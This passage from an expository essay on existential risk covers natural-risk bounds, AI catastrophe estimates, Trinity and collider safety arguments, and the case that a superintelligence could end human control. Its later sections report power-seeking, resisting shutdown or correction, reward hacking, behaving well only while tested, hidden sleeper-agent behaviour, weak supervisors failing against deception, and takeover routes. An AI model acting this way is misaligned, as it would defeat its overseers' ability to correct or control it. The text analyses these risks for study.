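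Over a century, the two figures for 200,000 years come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. They agree with the rounder limits that the philosopher Toby Ord had given in a talk, *Will We Cause Our Own Extinction?* (2015), which put the risk from all natural causes together below 1% a century, and probably below 0.1%. If the risk rose and fell over time, the limits apply to its average. Modern medicine or farming may have lowered natural risk since, which would put the true figure further below the limits.

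### The problem of survivorship bias

One objection is that a long record of survival might reflect luck, because only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a very long time to develop writing and science, then every species that dates its own fossils will find such a record, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this could make by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. They then recalculated the limit using only species that reach that point before dying out. In their simplest model, a species gains this ability by chance, with the same probability every year. Even if that probability is extremely low, the strictest limit rises by a factor of only 1.2, from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The 10% limit rises by less than a factor of two.

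The effect is small because species in a dangerous world have little time before they die out. Suppose that species last 1,000 years on average and would typically need a million years to develop science. Nearly all die out first. The few that succeed do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so their history is short. Scientists whose species has existed for 200,000 years are therefore probably not living in such a world.

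They also tried models in which the change becomes more likely over time or requires several steps. The bias stays modest unless the model makes an early arrival almost impossible. In the extreme version, science always takes a fixed time to arrive, say 200,000 years. Every observer then sees at least that much history, however high the extinction risk, so a record of that length is no evidence that the risk is low.

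Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this version because it leaves no room for chance. Parts of Africa had art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If some groups could be that far ahead, the timetable was not fixed. This evidence about art and tools is only suggestive, but a sceptic who replies that science is different would have to hold that an early start was nearly impossible, a very confident claim to make from one example.

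Other species provide a check that depends much less on human survival. The highest estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, and the typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Both figures put the extinction rate well below the limit. Even a generous count of 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years gives one every 30 million years.

By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than the 1-in-87,000 limit allows for events that kill everybody. Such eruptions are evidently survivable, since people in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago. Some climate records also show no severe volcanic winter in Africa at that time.

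### Dangers with no track record

The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Our ancestors survived asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, but they never faced nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, so their survival is no evidence about any of these.

The same formula gives a much weaker limit on the risk from a newer danger such as nuclear weapons, which people have lived with for about 80 years. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 35 would still have left a 10% chance of surviving that long, so the record cannot confidently rule out risks below that alarming level. Nobody has lived alongside a superintelligence for even one year, so the formula gives no upper limit on that risk.

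Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves compare natural extinction risk with the risk from nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit for all natural causes. The comparison is only an illustration, because it relies on Kennedy's guess and an assumed share of wars that would cause extinction. It explains why they think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit the evidence is speculative.

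Some dangers combine natural causes with modern conditions. Air travel could spread a natural disease much further than in the past, and a country might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The limit is still somewhat useful for these dangers. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at more than 1 in 1,000 has to explain how modern conditions raised the risk to at least 14 times the limit implied by our ancestors' survival record.

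### Six ways to estimate the odds for AI

When an event has no track record, forecasters often estimate its chance from a set of past events, called a reference class. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried six reference classes for superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The essay won a second prize in a contest on the future of AI run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, and offers its results as priors, meaning starting estimates for people to adjust in light of other arguments.

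For most classes he estimated either the chance of human extinction or the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. These are his figures for the first fifty years:

| Reference class | Extinction: range | Extinction: average | Control: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Serious defects in products | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | – |
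| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Other alleged threats of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | – | 20% |

The highest average for extinction is more than a thousand times the lowest. Some columns also mix different quantities. For example, the control figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the comparison with capable species. People already use this comparison when they argue about AI, and if greater intelligence leads to displacement, it should have done so among animals too. He cautions that biological causes such as disease and predation may have no counterpart in AI, and that superhuman AI may differ in kind from any animal.

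The figure depends heavily on which animals are included in the class. Counting humans alone gives 50%, the share of megafauna species that died out after humans arrived. But there are eight species of great ape, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so an average over all eight gives about 6%. An average over some 450 primate species gives 0.1%. The choice of class can therefore change the figure by a factor of 450, and the data are not enough to determine which class is right. He accepts that humans may be a special case, but also that the most intelligent species may be the best guide to something even more intelligent.

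In replies to readers of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff says he considered a comparison that might seem closer, the arrival of modern humans among other human species. He found perhaps one clear candidate for extinction by *Homo sapiens*, the Neanderthals, among about 18 species. That is also roughly 6%, but he left it out because he thought the evidence was too unclear.

Earlier inventions are the most obvious class to compare with a new technology. His method resembles the survival calculation above, with inventions in place of years. He starts with a standard statistical assumption for a probability about which nothing is known. If n threatening inventions have appeared and none has caused extinction, the estimate for the next is 1/(2n + 2). Nine broad categories of invention give 1/20, or 5%, while counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. He concedes that deciding which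 inventions once looked threatening is subjective, and that the starting assumption strongly affects the result. Nine safe outcomes are also very weak evidence, since even if each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

Other alleged threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, give the lowest odds. Freitas-Groff includes them because the case for extinction by AI also relies mainly on argument, and because killing every human is hard whatever the cause. The figures may be too low for AI, which, unlike an asteroid, could pursue people deliberately. They may also be too high, because the danger from these other threats is better established.

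He has little faith in the next two classes, existing AI systems and product defects. Existing AI systems have killed so few people that no statistical curve fits the data, and extending such a curve to eight billion deaths is close to guesswork. Product defects are well recorded, but they are very different failures, and the top figure of 58.5% is the share of car models recalled within fifty years.

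Governments and companies are relevant only to the question of control. They combine many minds, so they are arguably more intelligent than any individual, and they hold a large share of the world's wealth. But they consist of people, who may give them resources more willingly than they would give resources to an AI, and it is hard to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to its members.

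Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets a chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. His estimates for the share of resources under AI control range from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two sets of figures. However, AI control of resources does not necessarily mean that humans are disempowered.

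The essay's average for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the smallest value in its stated range, 34.3%, so at least one of its numbers is wrong. The exercise is more useful for showing what each forecast requires. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has to treat humanity's effect on large animals as the best guide or rely on arguments from outside the reference classes, while putting the risk near zero requires treating AI like an asteroid. Freitas-Groff says his own final estimates are higher than these priors.

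One reader objected that these comparisons understate the danger because a superintelligent AI might threaten every living thing, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop its machinery rusting. Freitas-Groff had limited his class of capable species to animals, which excluded cyanobacteria. Cyanobacteria are a precedent for organisms changing the atmosphere, but they took millions of years to do it, and life continued. The objection therefore depends on what a superintelligence might be able to do, which past frequencies can't confirm or refute.

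### Current estimates and their evidence

ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the main published estimates in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*. The evidence is best for asteroids. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those wider than 1 km, and the chance that one hits the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, though most such impacts would not kill everyone. Volcanic eruptions on the scale of those linked to mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction.

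He also cites the survival calculation of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, and Baum's caution that our ancestors did not depend on global supply chains, so a disaster they could survive might do more damage now. This matters less for extinction than for collapse, since scattered groups could still live as their ancestors did, but it does limit what the record can prove.

Estimates for human-made dangers are far less certain. One group of climate modellers calculates that famine after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, while another expects much less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave survivors less able to cope with other threats. One paper rates the chance of extinction from engineered diseases "extremely low", whereas Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the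 risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century.

Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10, most of his total of about 1 in 6 for all existential risks. These are personal judgements, which he offers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. They also include permanent losses short of extinction, so they are not directly comparable with Freitas-Groff's extinction figures. Critics consider Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

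A 2008 survey gave a similar total, a 19% chance of human extinction before 2100. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the respondents were specialists in global catastrophic risk, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran the survey at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked.

In a more recent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. The share varied with how the question was worded.

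## The Trinity test and the particle colliders

People can sometimes use known physics to calculate the chance of an unprecedented event. Physicists have done this twice with the whole world at stake, first for the atomic bomb and later for powerful particle colliders. Because the devices were new, humanity's long survival of natural hazards did not show that they were safe. A disaster would also have killed everyone, leaving no one to learn from it. These are therefore the closest precedents for the idea that humanity will get only one attempt at building a superintelligence safely.

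### Could a bomb ignite the air?

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, exploded one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller had asked in 1942 whether the heat of such a bomb could make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium. The energy released might trigger more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, was another worry, but Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that the nitrogen reaction was extremely unlikely to spread.

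Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked out the problem in Los Alamos report LA-602. They argued from energy balance that a nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from nuclear reactions than it loses.

The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they react only when moving extremely fast, which requires enormous temperatures. The fragments of each reaction heat the surrounding air. The air loses energy through its electrons, which take up some of this heat and radiate it away whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is transparent to that radiation, so the energy escapes and cannot sustain the reaction.

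Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react almost every time they touched, a far higher rate than experiments with other particles suggested. They also assumed that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one plausibly could, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced.

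Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell to only about 1.6 at temperatures a little above 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to anywhere near that temperature. A bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres might, but in such a large ball of hot air the escaping light would collide with electrons and carry off more energy. The physicists judged that this extra loss would make a chain reaction impossible.

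They concluded only that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and they could not rule out some more complex form of burning. They asked for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination.

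Sources disagree about whether the report came before the Trinity test. Hackaday places its findings about six months before the test, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, a year after it. If the later date is right, those who approved Trinity relied on earlier and less complete calculations. By 1946 Teller was thinking about hydrogen bombs, which explains why the report considers bombs much larger than the one at Trinity.

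Bethe's public statements grew firmer over time. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Decades later he insisted that it was impossible and that it was not a matter of probability.

### The "three in a million" figure

The safety factor in LA-602 is a ratio of energies, and converting it into odds would require further assumptions. LA-602 does not give the figure of about three in a million that many accounts attribute to the scientists as the chance of ignition.

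The figure comes from an interview that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, fourteen years after the test. Later accounts disagree about its size and meaning. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. The magazine Nautilus instead reports that Compton would go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million, a condition the scientists' estimate allegedly met. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000, which is ninety times the one in three million in Scientific American.

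The threshold version is the most believable, because "slightly less" is an odd way to report a calculated result but a natural way to say that a result fell below a limit. Whichever version is right, the number rests on one man's recollection as a novelist reported it, and no surviving calculation is known to produce it. But the physicist H. C. Dudley revived it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, and it has circulated as a historical risk estimate ever since.

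### Colliders and cosmic rays

The second episode began when physicists planned machines that drive beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, review the safety case for two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. People feared three disasters:

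- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one, and a bubble of altered space would spread at the speed of light and make the universe uninhabitable.
- **Strange matter.** A collision might make a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, a type absent from ordinary atoms. If such matter were stable and had the right charge, it could convert the whole Earth.
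- **Black holes.** A collision might create a tiny black hole that failed to evaporate and slowly consumed the planet.

The main reassurance was the cosmic ray argument. Fast particles from space have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with far more energy than any collider can supply. The Moon has survived, so such collisions are presumably harmless. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used the argument in 1983, to address the fear that a collider could trigger vacuum decay. Colliders therefore have a long natural record of similar events, which the atomic bomb lacked.

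However, cosmic-ray collisions differ from those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything dangerous it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without reacting. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so the debris can be almost stationary. For the RHIC safety report, Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions made, and new stars would eventually absorb it. If it were dangerous, more stars would explode than astronomers see. From this they calculated that the risk was below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

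This chain of reasoning has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the chain would be roughly 0.3%, over a million times the risk the chain was meant to establish.

### What survivors cannot see

In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the cosmic ray argument: it is subject to the same survivorship bias as the record of human survival. The problem is worst for vacuum decay, because a bubble moving at the speed of light would kill astronomers before any warning could reach them, whereas they might notice a wrecked moon or star.

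Tegmark and Bostrom got around this problem by asking when observers would exist. If disasters destroyed planets at a high rate, nearly all observers would live early in the universe's history, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed some nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if the rate were high, so the rate is probably low. They combined this with earlier work on how often natural collisions occur and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

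RHIC had already run for five years before the argument for its safety was corrected. The correction also has weak points, because it depends on a model of when planets formed and on reasoning about which observers we should expect to be.

The LHC made black holes a prominent concern. Physicists had assumed that any small black hole would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts. When some proposed using colliders to test that theory, critics asked what would happen if it was wrong. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments. First, several physical theories besides Hawking's imply that the black holes would decay. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left charged ones trapped in ordinary planets and stars, which have survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral,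 either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still observe.

Ord and colleagues admire this design because each argument offers protection if the one before it fails. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability in print. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford.

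### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody is that reliable. A safety report really estimates the chance of disaster on the condition that its reasoning is sound, and a reader also has to consider what happens if it isn't. Ord and colleagues write this as:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the number in the report. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

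Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, or 10^-9. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 10^-9 × 0.999 to the total risk, which is still about one in a billion. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 10^-2 × 10^-3 = 10^-5, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

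The result depends on the assumed 1%, though, as the same sum with other values shows:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues use the middle row as their example. They draw some evidence for the chance of a flaw from an analysis of biomedical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

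High-stakes physics can also go wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos designers expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The same laboratory had studied the same general kind of reaction less than ten years earlier, when it ruled out a burning atmosphere.

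Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance of disaster from the LHC would have to be for people to accept it. If society tolerated an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the overall chance of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive could not exceed about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to stay below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low value, and called for further analysis before the collider ran.

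That conclusion is too demanding. The chance of disaster given a flaw is not completely unknown, since a mistake in a proof of safety does not make the machine dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, the estimated risk went down. But nobody could have known that before doing the work, and the formula correctly shows that a figure like 10^-40 should not be taken at face value. Independent arguments, such as those of Giddings and Mangano, are a better answer than an even smaller estimate. Ord and colleagues also suggest appointing a team of critics to attack each safety assessment. The LHC has since run for years without harm, which is reassuring but does not rule out a risk of one in a million.

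### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark later moved from cosmology to AI, where he again proposed calculating the probability of a catastrophe. In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control, naming it after Compton's supposed estimate. They observe that regulators already set numerical limits on risk in other fields. American nuclear reactors, for example, must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

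As a first step, Engels and colleagues had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four simple games. Their projections suggest that supervision would often fail when the gap in ability is large. They do not claim to have measured the constant. Because the games were simplified and the stronger models were only role-playing deception, they recommend repeating the experiments in more realistic settings.

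A single risk figure may not be enough, because Trinity was one explosion, whereas developers may put human control at risk again with each new generation of systems. The chance of keeping control shrinks with each round, just as the chance of surviving natural hazards shrinks with each year. With a 10% risk every year, the chance of keeping control drops to one half in under seven years, while with a 1% risk it takes 69 years.

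Tegmark thinks companies should have to supply such evidence. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compared AI with medicine, where a manufacturer must quantify the side effects and convince independent experts that the benefits outweigh them. A company selling a very powerful AI would likewise have to show that it could keep the system under control. His opponent, the former White House adviser Dean Ball, replied that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that researchers would have to build at least large parts of one to find out.

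Ball's reply points to the main difficulty with the constant, which is that there are no equations for what a superintelligence would want or be able to do. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could do their calculation because they had equations for how electrons radiate and an upper limit on how often nuclei collide. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control have paid less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models, because they concentrate on preventing superintelligence or aligning it in advance.

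Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, and they vary widely. Ball put his chance of doom at 0.01% in the debate, then wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. Engels and colleagues cite a figure of 10% to 20% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026), Tegmark put the chance of losing control within a few decades at "way above 50%" if the race to build superintelligence went on unchecked. These people are not all estimating the same outcome, but differences in definition do not explain such a wide gap.

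A rough number may still be better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that when a decision is unavoidable, people have to rely on contested expert judgement, and that the worse the possible outcome, the less likely it needs to be before a warning deserves attention. This is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it does not make the experts' guesses comparable to LA-602. Calling the result a constant suggests a precision that even Compton's number lacked.

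The formula for flawed arguments also matters much less for AI. It greatly changes a claimed risk of one in a billion but barely changes one of 10%, because the chance of a mistake is small by comparison. It would become important if a developer announced that its system had only a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping control. Readers would then need to know how often arguments of that kind are wrong, and AI has almost no track record from which to estimate this.

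### How close the likeness is

The disasters feared from Trinity and the colliders closely resemble the worst AI scenarios in reach, severity and permanence. Igniting the atmosphere or creating a stable strangelet would have killed everyone, and probably all other life, leaving no unaffected region from which to recover. The people in danger had also not agreed to the risk. A small group decided in secret to go ahead with the Trinity test in 1945, though the debate about the colliders was public.

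The physicists could settle most of the question without risking the disaster, an advantage that AI developers lack. They could fire a few nitrogen nuclei at a target and measure the reactions, and the results would hold for the whole atmosphere because nuclei behave the same way in a small experiment as in a large one. Results from a small AI system might not hold for a larger one, since a system's abilities can change as developers enlarge it. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Some campaigners want proof of safety before training begins, but the theory needed to provide it does not yet exist.

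The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects the comparison for another reason. *Why They Disagree* (2025) summarises his view that superintelligence will arrive through a series of gradually smarter systems, and that no single machine will suddenly take over. Engineers made turbojets safe by refining them over decades, without first discovering a general principle of safety, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. If he is right, AI development will have no single moment like the one before the Trinity test.

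Gradual progress would help, because each system could teach developers something about the next. When a turbojet fails, investigators can examine the wreckage and fix other aircraft. LeCun's argument depends on early AI failures being similarly survivable and informative, up to the point where systems become able to resist correction. Even after many safe steps, developers could still be making a first attempt when they go past that point.

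## The argument that one superintelligent AI could end human control for good

A superintelligence with the wrong goals might stop people from correcting it, unlike the turbojets in LeCun's analogy, which engineers could repair when they failed.

Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its central thesis, according to the outline *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome if machine intelligence grows explosively. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a version that needs neither a sudden jump in ability nor a single dominant system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the most confident case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues for the same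 conclusion. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

### From capability to permanent control

The versions differ in detail, but the reasoning has five steps:

1. People build an AI system far more capable than they are.
2. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
3. Resources and power would help with almost any goal, so the system seeks them.
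4. It gains a large enough lead to overcome all human opposition.
5. It prevents anyone from correcting it or switching it off, so the loss is permanent.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal, so we can't count on a very intelligent system to come to see that harming people is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but would not make it try to win.

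An AI could develop unintended goals because developers don't write its goals directly. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well on some measure, and the measure may be a poor substitute for what they want. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even with a perfect measure, a system might learn to pursue something else that happened to go along with high scores during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar that now leads them to junk food.

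The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this comparison is weak. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, he points out that developers can deliberately shape training, which makes it more like animal breeding. He suggests that people bred for friendliness would probably be friendly, though breeding might stop working once their abilities far exceeded ours.

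Carlsmith divides the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI agents that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
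| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10%. Using low and high values for the individual claims gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He warned that people may be reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, which lowers the total more as the number of claims grows. In his fifth figure, the most relevant to permanence, he thought people would more likely than not keep control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

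### Resources as a means to other goals

The machine in Bostrom's early example took over the solar system only because more computing power would help it solve its problem. Bostrom later named this pattern instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would all benefit from staying in operation, keeping their present goals, improving their abilities and acquiring resources. This would be true even if they had no instinct for survival, because a system cannot finish its task once someone switches it off, and it will no longer pursue its old goal once someone gives it a new one.

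Some mathematical results also support this argument. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a proof that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies for most goals tend to involve gaining power. For example, suppose a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks all four outcomes at random, its favourite will be one of those three 75% of the time. If a running system could choose among 999 outcomes, it would do better to keep running 99.9% of the time.

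However, training does not pick goals at random, and developers select against systems that refuse to shut down. A system could also try to stay switched on without trying to overthrow humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish a strong enough version of the claim. Even if power would be useful to a system, the system might not seek it. A delivery-planning system might do better with a whole country's computers, but it would seize them only if it judged the benefit worth the risk and had learned nothing that ruled out such a plan.

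Carlsmith accepts that most people aren't especially hungry for power, but he thinks this is largely because power is hard to get. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. A superintelligence might find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque. He also grants that training could produce systems that never consider plans to gain power, though a system that understood how useful power was would have to keep ignoring its usefulness.

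In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power. For example, money may be more useful than political office for one goal and less useful for another. Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That condition fits the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument better than it fits today's AI systems. The case for power-seeking is therefore strongest once a system is already close to absolute power, and Bostrom's argument still needs an explanation of how the system got there.

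### A lead that nobody could overcome

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. The technology this requires depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, notes that weapons sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough now. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and historians can still argue about whether it could have used them to rule the world.

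Bostrom thought that an AI with such an advantage could form a singleton, a world order with only one decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government would also be a singleton, so the word does not imply a disaster. But a hostile singleton run by an AI would be unusually hard to remove. It would not age or face foreign enemies as human dictators do, and it could make exact copies of itself instead of depending on officials who might turn against it. If it also ran its own power stations and factories, a general strike would not stop it.

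Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people containing it. A power-seeking AI would work against them, which is why a failure of control could be permanent even if nothing physical had broken. The permanence is still a forecast, since a singleton's hardware could fail or its goals could change as it modified itself.

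A ruling AI might still gain something from keeping people alive. Economists have known since David Ricardo that a stronger party can benefit from trading with one that is worse at everything. MIRI replies that the stronger party has no reason to trade once it gains more by replacing the weaker one. People relied on horses until they had cars, and many horses were then made into glue. Horses didn't die out, because people are fond of them. Whether humans would survive in the same way depends on what the AI values, which is the subject of the argument's second step.

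Humans could also go extinct without any AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage. For example, an AI could kill everyone but fail to achieve lasting dominance, because it would stop working once nobody maintained the electricity supply.

### Reaching everyone at once

Anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the same AI model, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. Carlsmith suggests that such copies might coordinate much better than human groups. The copies could reach banks, laboratories, power grids and billions of people through the internet. A system with many skills could also use gains in one field to advance in another. For example, it could use money from fraud or legitimate trade to pay for computers to run more copies.

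MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but it expects them to plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which they could build and test quickly. These could then multiply exponentially. If one machine copied itself once a day and every copy did the same, there would be more than a billion within thirty days.

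Bacteria multiply faster than that when they have enough food, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine that gathers its own materials and copies itself. Carlsmith lists other obstacles: chip factories cost billions of dollars, large laboratories attract attention, and an AI that hacks computers would have to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Whether an AI that overcame these obstacles could physically kill every human is a separate question.

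Some of the argument's assumptions were already true by 2026. Companies were running many copies of one model at once and letting AI agents write software and use the internet. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, agents it was testing broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. There is also evidence that ordinary safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place. MIRI cites the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model secret instructions that it concealed during tests. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiments did not measure how often it would arise by accident.

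The later steps are still conjecture. Nobody has shown an AI system that can pursue its own goal for months while its developers try to stop it, maintain its own supply of chips and electricity, or come close to a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether other life would recover

MIRI argues that the danger extends beyond humans to other living things. If an AI built self-replicating machinery fast enough, waste and heat from its projects could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

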